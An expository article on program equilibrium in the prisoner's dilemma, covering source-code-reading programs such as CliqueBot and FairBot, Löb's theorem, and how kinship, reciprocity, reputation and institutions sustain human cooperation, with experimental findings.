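# Program equilibrium: cooperation between agents that can read each other's source code, and why it is rare among humans

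## What changes when players can read each other's programs?

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It applies when each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before choosing a move for its owner. The concept matters mostly for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Game theory predicts that two ordinary players who play once will betray each other. Two programs that read each other can cooperate, and neither owner could have gained by submitting a different program. Humans almost never cooperate this way and rely instead on kinship, repeated dealings, reputation and institutions.

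### The game without code

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story about prison sentences so that an audience of psychologists could follow the idea.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each pay 1 to give the other 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which paying is cooperating (C) and keeping the money is defecting (D). In the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

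| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Whatever Ben does, she gets exactly 1 more by defecting because she avoids the cost of cooperating. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. It is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees her at least 0. Ben faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

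A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 0 to −1. If both players cooperate, either can rise from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can rise from −1 to 0 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. This assumes a one-shot game, in which the players will not meet again and so cannot respond to a defection later.

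Each player would like to say "I will cooperate if you will", but the game only lets them pick C or D. Some theorists tried to get the effect of this conditional by reasoning alone. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in identical positions must reach identical conclusions, so each should cooperate, knowing the other will too. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called this "clearly an unusual argument" and did not want to settle the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation, so he replaced the people with computer programs and asked what happens when each program receives the other's code as input.

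### Submitting a program instead of a move

The modern definition comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). In its example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would gain from access to the other's space but would prefer to keep their own closed. Each sends a program to a shared computer to make the decision for them.

Call the original game, with its moves C and D, the base game. The program game built on it works as follows.

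1. Each player chooses a program from an agreed set of admissible programs, without knowing which program the other has chosen.
2. The computer gives each program the text of the other as input, and each program outputs C or D.
3. The players receive the payoffs that the base game assigns to those two moves.

Let $U_1(p_1, p_2)$ and $U_2(p_1, p_2)$ be the payoffs to the first and second players when they submit programs $p_1$ and $p_2$. The pair $(p_1, p_2)$ is a program equilibrium if $U_1(p_1, p_2) \ge U_1(q, p_2)$ and $U_2(p_1, p_2) \ge U_2(p_1, q)$ for every admissible program $q$, so neither player gains by submitting a different program. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs.

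The programs read each other only after both players have committed to them. Ann therefore has to write hers without seeing Ben's, and it must include a response to any program he might submit.

The definition also requires every program to finish. If a program runs forever, it never produces a move, and the payoffs are undefined. Tennenholtz uses a small programming language without loops, so every program halts. Howard limits the running time or the number of steps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires a set of programs in which each program halts when given any program in the set as input.

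The dominance argument fails in the program game because it compares Ann's two moves while holding Ben's move fixed. Only Ben's program is fixed, and it can produce different moves when it reads different code. Ann's choice of program may therefore change Ben's move, so defecting no longer guarantees her a gain of 1.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

The simplest program to exploit this cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named it CliqueBot.

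```
def CliqueBot(other_program):
    if other_program == text_of_CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy finds that the two texts match, so both output C and the players earn 2 each. If Ben switches to any other program, Ann's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. Ben then earns 0 if his new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both less than the 2 he earned before. The same holds for Ann, so the two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

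The table compares CliqueBot with the two programs that ignore their input, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each entry is the payoff to the player who submits the program on the left.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

CliqueBot exploits an unconditional cooperator just as DefectBot does. It is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating while the other program defects against it. In the table, it differs from DefectBot only in scoring 2 against a copy of itself.

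Howard, who called the same program MIRROR, imagined a tournament in which five copies of it and five unconditional defectors each play every other entrant once. With the payoffs used here, each MIRROR earns 2 from each of its four twins and nothing from the defectors, 8 in all, while the defectors earn 0. (Howard's own payoffs, which award 1 for mutual defection, gave 13 against 9.)

Access to source code adds a cooperative equilibrium to the program game, but cooperation is still not an equilibrium of the base game, in which players simply choose C or D. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium of the program game. If both players submit DefectBot, each earns 0, and neither can earn more by switching programs, because the other's DefectBot defects whatever it reads. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the base game in which each player makes a definite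 move is also an equilibrium of the program game, where the players submit programs that make those moves unconditionally.

We can't dismiss the bad equilibrium just because CliqueBot never does worse than DefectBot in the table, which covers only three of an unlimited number of programs. Another program could cooperate with DefectBot and defect against everything else, in which case DefectBot would earn 3 against it and CliqueBot would earn 0. Such a program would be strange, but the rules allow it, so a player who submits CliqueBot is relying on some expectation about what the other player will submit.

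### How a program can know its own text

CliqueBot needs its own text so that it can compare the other program with itself. Tennenholtz's language supplies this text through built-in names for the files that the players submit. He credits John von Neumann's work on computer architecture in the 1940s with the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare.

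A programmer without the built-in name can use a trick called quining, which stores only half of the program. A program cannot hold a complete copy of itself as stored data, because that copy would have to contain a further copy, and so on without end. Howard explains the trick with a recipe in English before he gives any code. The text consists of some instructions, A, followed by the same words in quotation marks, "A". A reader following the instructions checks that the first part of the other text matches the quoted words, and that the rest is the quoted words again, this time inside quotation marks. The stored string serves as a model for both the instructions and the quotation, so the text does not have to contain a complete copy of itself.

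His BASIC version is 37 lines long. The first 18 lines are the instructions, the next 18 hold the same instructions as data, and the last is END. The program goes through its data twice, comparing the opponent's lines first with the plain instructions and then with the instructions preceded by the word DATA. It then prints "Same Program" or "Different Program". Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that the trick works for computable functions generally.

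### Two objections to the proof

Two programs can cooperate without being identical. Howard made this point in reply to the objection that two players running the same program are really one player, which leaves no game to play. A program could find the part of its opponent's code that handles the prisoner's dilemma and compare only that part with its own, so two programs that differ greatly elsewhere could still cooperate. He also described a pair of programs, P and Q, each of which recognises the other but not itself. P and Q cooperate with each other, but two copies of P would defect. The pair is an equilibrium for the same reason as before, since P defects against any replacement for Q. The result therefore depends on each program recognising a particular text, which can be the code of a very different program.

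Wärneryd (2009) raises a more technical objection in *Observable Strategies*. The equilibrium check is suspiciously easy because CliqueBot punishes every alternative, so nobody has to specify them. But an equilibrium strategy is a best choice from a set, and Wärneryd shows that no such set exists if strategies are perfectly observable and every logically possible strategy is allowed. Suppose someone claims to have listed every rule for responding to an opponent's rule with C or D. Define a new rule that responds to each rule on the list with the opposite of what that rule plays against itself. The new rule differs from every rule on the list in at least one case, so the list was incomplete.

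Programs avoid the problem because, as Wärneryd accepts, they include only the rules that somebody can write down, not every logically possible rule. The requirement that programs halt excludes some rules. A program that always did the opposite of what its opponent does against the opponent's own copy would, on meeting its own copy, have to output the opposite of its own output. It cannot halt with an answer, so it is not admissible.

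### Where the idea came from

Several people arrived at CliqueBot independently. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore suggested studying players who carry their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a single integer that encodes an entire text. Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. Preston McAfee worked out the self-recognising program and its use in the dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard published the same result in 1988, having learned of McAfee's paper just in time to add a note. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the setting in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*.

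Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in 2004 and defined it as an equilibrium in the choice of programs. He also proved that programs that read each other can sustain a range of payoffs in any finite game, not just the prisoner's dilemma, and that some of these payoffs are much worse for the players than mutual cooperation.

### What an extra space does

Suppose now that Ann and Ben have never been in contact, and each writes CliqueBot after reading about it. Ann indents with four spaces and Ben with two. Because the texts differ, both programs output D and both players get 0. A comment, a renamed variable or a different programming language has the same effect. If there were ten equally natural ways to write the program and each player picked one at random, they would match one time in ten and earn 0.2 each on average instead of 2.

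Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line of his program, and changing the stored data to match, creates a new type that recognises only itself. A population of such programs splits into groups that cooperate internally but defect against each other over trivial differences, which he thought "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues compare this to a war between incompatible cliques. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

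A mismatched CliqueBot at least isn't exploited, and it earns 0, the same as under mutual defection. Players who can talk beforehand can easily avoid the mismatch by agreeing on a text. Since the agreed text is an equilibrium, each then has a reason to submit it even though nothing binds them to their word. But this doesn't help in the interesting case, where strangers write their programs separately without talking first.

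An obvious fix is to give the program a list of acceptable texts. The programmer must then list only programs that will cooperate back, so their lists must include this program too. Barasz and colleagues object that whoever compiles the list does all the real reasoning, not the program. In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama proved that there are "kin recognition" programs, which cooperate if and only if the opponent is kin to them, but this leaves open which programs count as kin.

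It would be better to ignore the text and cooperate if the other program behaves the same way as mine on every input. But no program can check this in general. Levine and Szentes (2006) showed in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* that whether two Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a program) are functionally equivalent is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers correctly in every case. This follows from the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a program ever finishes. For any program X, we can write a new program that first runs X and then behaves exactly like CliqueBot. The new program is equivalent to CliqueBot if and only if X finishes. A reliable test of equivalence could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

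van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, proposed to compare neither texts nor whole behaviours. Their strategies are small decision trees in which each branch carries a condition on what the players do, including what they are doing at this very moment. "I cooperate if and only if the other cooperates" becomes a legitimate strategy. Conditions of this sort can be circular, so the authors define a coherent outcome as a combination of moves in which every move is justified by the condition attached to it. To find such outcomes they borrow from model checking, a family of techniques with which engineers verify that a system with finitely many states has some required property.

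For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma the possibilities are few enough to check by hand.

| The first player cooperates | The second player cooperates | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | if and only if the first does | both cooperate |
| if and only if the second does | if and only if the first does | both cooperate; both defect |
| if and only if the second does | if and only if the first defects | none |
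| if and only if the first does | if and only if the second does | all four |

In the last row each player's condition refers only to that player's own move, so any move justifies itself.

This solves the problem with spaces. Mutual cooperation remains coherent even if one player writes the condition as "the other cooperates" and the other writes it as a double negative with the same meaning. A player with this condition also never cooperates with a defector in any coherent outcome. The drawback is in the second row, which is the case that matters. When both players adopt the natural conditional strategy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally coherent, and because coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, it can't be used to select the outcome both players prefer. Deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is also NP-complete in general, which means there is no known fast method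 that always works.

van der Hoek and colleagues answer that ordinary games, too, may have no Nash equilibrium, one, or several, and that nobody discards the concept for that reason. The comparison is fair for a theorist who wants to describe possible outcomes. It is less help to someone writing a program, because the program has to output one move, and Barasz and colleagues object on just this ground that the approach does not yield an algorithm. Programs that do return a move, and still judge their opponent by its conduct instead of its spelling, came from two other directions: searching for a proof of what the other program will do, and running it to see.

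## What makes cooperation pay when nobody can read the other's decision rule?

People have no source code to exchange. When two people cooperate in a situation like Ann and Ben's, neither has inspected the other's decision rule, meaning the dispositions and reasoning that determine what a person does. Something else has to make up for the 1 that each gives up by cooperating.

Biologists worked out much of the theory. They ask a slightly different question from game theorists, which is whether a behaviour becomes more common from one generation to the next, even if nobody reasons about it. They therefore measure payoffs in offspring. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) starts from the game in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. Here c is 1 and b is 3.

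Suppose 101 individuals meet at random and 50 of them are cooperators. Each cooperator has 49 cooperators among its 100 possible partners, so it earns 3 × 0.49 − 1 = 0.47 on average. Each defector has 50, so it earns 3 × 0.50 = 1.5. Defectors do better in every other mixture too, so cooperators die out. Cooperators can do as well as defectors only if their help reaches other cooperators more often than it would under random meeting.

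### Kinship

William Hamilton showed in 1964 how this can happen among relatives. Consider a gene that inclines its carriers to help a sibling, at a cost of 1 offspring to the helper and a benefit of 3 to the sibling. Let r, the relatedness, be the probability that the sibling has the same gene by common descent. Each act of help then adds 3r copies of the gene on average and removes 1. In general the gene spreads if rb > c, which gives Hamilton's rule:

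$$r > \frac{c}{b}$$

With these payoffs, the threshold is 1/3. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so helping one gains half a copy on net, while helping a half-sibling, with a relatedness of 1/4, loses a quarter of a copy. For cousins, whose relatedness is 1/8, the benefit would have to be more than eight times the cost. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the sacrifice breaks even.

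The same rule follows if we add r times the other player's payoff to each player's own. A full sibling facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. Facing a defector, the sibling gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases, so full siblings no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

This works without anyone reading a genome, because animals and people judge relatedness by cues such as having grown up in the same household. These cues can be wrong fairly often. If 80% of nestmates are full siblings and the rest are unrelated, average relatedness is 0.4 and selection still favors helping nestmates. If the share of full siblings drops to 60%, average relatedness falls to 0.3 and selection no longer favors helping.

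Kin selection somewhat resembles CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because help goes to likely copies of the gene that causes the helping. But CliqueBot cooperates only when it can count on cooperation in return, whereas Hamilton's rule holds even if the sibling never helps back. Apart from hypothetical "green-beard" genes, which would give their carriers a visible label, the mechanism works only among relatives.

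### Repeated dealings

Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that unrelated individuals can cooperate if they keep meeting, since whoever receives help today can return it later. Suppose Ann and Ben play again with probability w after each round, so that they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Ben plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Ann's previous move.

If Ann plays tit for tat too, both cooperate throughout and she expects 2/(1 − w). If she always defects, she gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat is better for her if

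$$\frac{2}{1-w} > 3, \quad \text{that is, if } w > \frac{1}{3}.$$

Cooperating pays more than defecting if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b, or 1/3 here. At w = 1/2, she expects 4 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. At w = 1/5, she expects only 2.5 from cooperating, so she should defect. If she instead alternates, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next, she earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on until the game ends. This beats steady cooperation only if w is below 1/3.

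The calculation assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If players knew, they would have no reason to cooperate in that round, since no later round could reward them. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and ran two tournaments. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Each program had access to its opponent's past moves but not its code. Past moves are weaker evidence than code, since a program that cooperates nine times and then defects can look exactly like tit for tat until the tenth round. Tit for tat still works because its choice depends only on the opponent's last move, and there will probably be another round in which to respond.

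Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If Ben defects once by accident, Ann answers with a defection, Ben answers hers, and they keep taking turns defecting. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a generous version that forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, here 2/3. In a long relationship, forgiving more often than this would make defection profitable. At this rate, a partner who defects saves 1 now but has a one-in-three chance of losing 3 in the next round, so defecting breaks even on average.

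Cooperation is also hard to start. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors loses 1 to each of them and gains nothing. Tit for tat does better than constant defection once its share of the population exceeds (1 − w)/2w, which is half the population at w = 1/2 and one in eighteen at w = 0.9.

### Reputation

Ann can have a reason to treat Ben well even if she never meets him again, provided other people hear about it. Nowak and Sigmund modelled this in 1998. In the simplest form of their model, a cooperator helps everyone except those it knows to be defectors, and it knows a given partner's record with probability q.

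Two cooperators earn 2 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 0 if the cooperator has heard about the defector, which happens with probability q, and 3 otherwise, so it expects 3(1 − q). Cooperators do better if 2 > 3(1 − q), or q > 1/3. In general, if cooperating gives the other player b and takes c from the cooperator, the condition is b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b. This threshold has the same form as the one for repeated meetings, with the chance of being recognised in place of the chance of meeting again.

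The information now comes from other people, so it can be false or incomplete. If Carol sees Ann refuse to help Ben and doesn't know that Ben is a cheat, she will conclude that Ann is a defector, and Ann will lose help for following the strategy. Reputation therefore works much better when reports include the reason for a refusal, which requires language and a lot of gossip.

The table gives payoffs for these mechanisms, with w and q both set to 1/2. In the rows for relatives, the payoff includes r times what the relative gets. In the repeated game, the cooperator plays tit for tat and the defector always defects.

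| | Cooperator meets cooperator | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator | Defector meets defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, once** | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Full siblings** | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Half-siblings** | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 | 0 |
| **Repeated game** | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Known reputation** | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Full siblings do better by cooperating whether their partner cooperates or defects. Repetition and reputation make cooperation the best reply only to a cooperator, so a population of defectors can persist. The program game has the same weakness, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

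Nowak's other two rules depend on how a population is arranged, and they don't require anyone to inspect a decision rule either. If individuals interact only with their neighbours in a network, cooperators can prevail when b/c is greater than the average number of neighbours, so here the average must be below three. If the population consists of competing groups, cooperation can evolve when b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups.

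### How institutions reach strangers

Relatedness between strangers is close to zero. A traveller passing through a city is unlikely to deal with the same shopkeeper again, and the shopkeeper knows nothing about the traveller's past. Punishment, norms, courts and markets can make up for these gaps, mostly by exposing what people do and penalizing betrayal.

In Ann and Ben's game, defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so any expected penalty above 1 removes the temptation to defect. A fine of 4 is enough if the authorities catch more than a quarter of defectors.

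Punishing defectors takes time and invites retaliation, and everyone would prefer somebody else to do it. Rand and Nowak (2013), in *Human cooperation*, warn against confusing the interaction structures that can make cooperation evolve with behaviours, such as costly punishment, that need an evolutionary explanation themselves. Evolutionary models generally explain punishment by adding reputation, networks or competition between groups, so it tends to strengthen other mechanisms instead of replacing them.

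Sanctions also raise cooperation in experiments. In *Institutions and Cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) combined six decades of research, covering 229,528 participants, on prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits all of them. Of the rules that groups can adopt, those allowing communication and those allowing rewards and punishments raised cooperation most.

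Sanctions also worked better when participants kept the same partners. The estimates in the supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* imply that sanctions would raise a 50% cooperation rate to about 58% when partners change and about 63% when they stay the same. Keeping the same partners had no significant benefit by itself. These estimates compare very different experiments, and the full statistical model accounts for only about an eighth of the variation between them.

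A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, which others back with approval and disapproval. Children seem to acquire norms of generosity at about 8 to 10. According to ASU Now's *Choose the generous reward* (2019), children's generosity differed between societies only from about that age, when their choices began to resemble those of the adults around them. At about the same age, children in every society in the study became more responsive to being told which option was "right". Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2021), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, take similar evidence from eight societies as a sign that children have internalised the norms by then. Someone who has internalised a norm feels guilt or shame when they break it, even if nobody is watching.

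Courts judge conduct that somebody can prove, so they can enforce an agreement without knowing how either party makes decisions. If Ann and Ben sign an agreement to pay each other and Ben keeps his money, a judge can order him to pay damages, given evidence of what he promised and what he did. The same applies to contracts in which one side's duty depends on what the other side does.

Markets often reduce the dilemma. A shop hands over the goods as the customer pays, so neither has much opportunity to cheat. When payment and delivery happen at different times, public reviews raise q, the chance that the next customer knows the seller's record. A lasting brand has the same effect as a high w, because although the firm may never see a particular customer again, it will serve thousands of others who can learn how it treated that one.

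### What people do when all of this is missing

An experimenter can remove these supports by having anonymous strangers play a single prisoner's dilemma for real money. Around half of the participants still cooperate, even though a player who cares only about the money should defect.

In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) had 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, each play eight different prisoner's dilemmas. The options had neutral labels. Participants had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing, and they learned nothing about other people's choices until the end. In a second experiment, 1,609 online workers each played one of the eight games.

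In two of these games, as in Ann and Ben's, defecting gains a player about the same amount whatever the other player does. Their benefit-to-cost ratios, calculated here from the payoffs, are about 4 and 1.3.

| | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit about 4 times the cost** | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| **Benefit about 1.3 times the cost** | 28% | 42% | 53% |
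| **Range over all eight games** | 28–49% | 40–60% | 47–64% |

Only a minority of the people who played all eight games behaved the same way throughout. A quarter of the students always defected and 8% always cooperated, compared with 17% and 13% of the online workers.

Even at these rates, a player in Ann and Ben's game would still earn 1 more by defecting.

Researchers disagree about which features of the payoffs matter. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the risk of cooperating while the other player defects best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the data using only the 36 games that meet the strict definition of a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation also gives the highest total payoff. The estimated effect of risk fell from −0.255 to −0.045 and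 was no longer statistically significant. With so few games this isn't decisive, but their own experiments found no clear effect of risk either. Cooperation rose most reliably with the gap between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Broader averages are similar, though they mix one-shot and repeated games. David Sally's 1995 review of 37 studies found cooperation rates from 5% to 96.9%, with an average of 47.4%. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 American studies with 63,342 participants. Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* reports that the estimated rate rose from 38% in 1956 to 46% in 2017.

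Strangers also cooperate outside the United States. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, analysed 1,506 studies from 70 societies and found similar levels of cooperation between strangers in all of them. Differences in the rule of law, religion, trust and values did not explain the little variation between societies.

This seems hard to reconcile with the best-known cross-cultural experiments. In *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran economic games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In one of these, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.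 Offers tended to be higher in societies with more market trade and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family.

The two findings are probably compatible. A generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from fear of rejection, which plays no part in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The findings also come from different kinds of societies. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have exaggerated the differences between modern societies, but the differences among foragers and herders could still be larger.

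### Preferences or habits?

People may cooperate in these experiments because they care about more than their own money. Suppose Ann values each unit Ben receives at a fraction a of one of her own. Cooperating is then worth 3a − 1 more to her than defecting, so she cooperates if a > 1/3. This is Hamilton's rule with a, her concern for Ben, in place of relatedness.

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis defend a more specific version called strong reciprocity. Strong reciprocators are willing to cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off in the long run. Bowles and Gintis argue that such people helped their groups outcompete others, so the disposition spread through genes and culture together.

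The economist Ken Binmore thinks that habit explains most of this cooperation. People spend their lives in repeated games, where cooperating often benefits them. They bring their habits into the laboratory and need time to notice that the game there is different. Someone with a strong habit of cooperating may well experience it as a preference, so the habit and preference theories both predict plenty of cooperation from a newcomer who plays once. Gächter and colleagues' large single-game experiment therefore gives little help in choosing between them.

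People's choices should be more revealing once they have experience with the game. In repeated public-goods experiments, contributions typically start at around half of what players could give and then fall round by round. Binmore would expect this if people were learning where their interest lies, but people who are willing to contribute only if others do would also give less after seeing others hold back. James Andreoni tried to separate these explanations in 1988 by unexpectedly restarting the game after ten rounds. Contributions jumped back up in groups that stayed together. This is hard to explain if players had simply learned to be selfish, although they may have had strategic reasons for trying to get cooperation going again.

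The best evidence for strong reciprocity comes from punishment. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) reshuffled the groups in a public-goods game after every round so that no two players met twice. Players still paid to reduce the earnings of those who had contributed little, although they could not benefit if the offenders later contributed more. Defenders of the habit theory can reply that anger at cheats is also a habit from ordinary life, where it does bring benefits. They may be right, but almost any self-sacrificing behaviour towards strangers could have been useful somewhere else, so explaining punishment this way weakens the theory's predictions.

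The large meta-analyses are little help here. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation between repeated and one-shot games, or between studies that paid participants and those that used hypothetical money. People who carefully calculated their interest should have cooperated more when they would meet again, so the result suggests that many participants weren't calculating, which is consistent with both theories. The comparison between repeated and one-shot games is also a poor test of the condition w > c/b, because it combines very different kinds of repeated games, including those with a known last round.

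These analyses also do not independently confirm one another, because Yuan's group and Jin's group both drew on the same collection of 2,636 studies from 78 societies, described in *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022).

The similarity between modern societies is evidence against any version of the habit theory in which cooperation with strangers depends on good local courts or high local trust, but not against Binmore's broader claim, because people everywhere have repeated dealings. Overall, the evidence makes it hard to believe that one-shot cooperation is only a mistake that people would stop making with experience. It doesn't establish where the disposition to cooperate comes from, and competition between groups remains only one possible explanation.

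Expectations about the other player matter a great deal under either theory. In Gächter and colleagues' single-game experiment, a participant who was certain that the other person would cooperate was about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one who was certain they would defect, after allowing for payoffs and personal characteristics. The decision to cooperate may partly cause the expectation, since people who have decided to cooperate may assume that others are like them. But for someone who only wants money, the expectation should make no difference. Many participants apparently wanted to cooperate if the other person would, and had to guess whether they would.

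## How can two different programs prove that they will cooperate?

A program that can read another program's source code can look for a proof that the other will cooperate, instead of guessing. The simplest program of this kind is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

```
def FairBot(other_program):
    if there is a proof that other_program(FairBot) == C:
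        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot's choice depends on what the other program does, so an extra space in that program's code makes no difference. CooperateBot returns C whatever it reads, which is easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot doesn't cooperate, so no sound proof can show that it does, and FairBot defects against it.

If Ann and Ben both submit FairBot, their programs can both cooperate, though this is hard to see. Each program cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, so any proof about one seems to need an earlier proof about the other, without end. Both searches would then fail, and both programs would defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question got it wrong at first,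 himself included. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% expected defection after five minutes of discussion.

The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission. The proof relies on a theorem of mathematical logic about statements that would be true if they were provable.

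### Proofs about proofs

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a list line by line. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

All of PA's statements are about numbers, but every program has a Gödel number, so "Ben's program outputs C when it reads Ann's" can be translated into arithmetic. Proofs also have Gödel numbers, so "There is a proof of P in PA" is a statement about numbers too. Logicians write it as □P and read it as "P is provable".

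P and □P are different statements. If P is "Ben's program cooperates", then □P is "PA can prove that Ben's program cooperates". A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. The results below assume that PA is sound, which means that □P → P ("if PA can prove P, then P is true") holds for every P. It doesn't follow that PA can itself prove □P → P, and Martin Löb showed in 1955 exactly when it can.

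### Löb's theorem

$$\text{If PA proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. If PA could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it, then by Löb's theorem PA could prove the hypothesis itself. In general, PA can prove that a statement is true if PA proves it only when PA can already prove the statement.

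The argument uses three facts about provability, all of which reflect PA's ability to check proofs:

- If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- PA proves that if P → Q and P are both provable, then Q is provable.
- PA proves □P → □□P.

Now suppose that PA proves □P → P.

1. A relative of the quining trick produces a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P".
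2. If L is provable, then so is □L → P, because the two are equivalent. □L is provable as well, by the last fact in the list. Together they make P provable. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves □L → □P.
3. PA also proves □P → P, by assumption, and therefore □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
5. Since PA proves L, it proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → P, PA proves P.

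Nothing in the argument goes round in an endless circle. The self-reference is all inside the sentence L, and the proof is finite.

### Two FairBots, line by line

Suppose Ann and Ben wrote FairBot separately and their source code differs. Let A be the statement that Ann's program cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's program cooperates with Ann's.

1. PA proves □B → A, because Ann's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ben's does. Likewise, PA proves □A → B.
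2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting these together gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs output C.

Each step of the proof depends only on what the programs do, so they still cooperate if they differ in spacing, variable names or programming language. Ann and Ben don't need the same axioms either. Barasz and colleagues point out that one FairBot could search for proofs in PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus an axiom that it is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, because the proof uses only what the two systems have in common.

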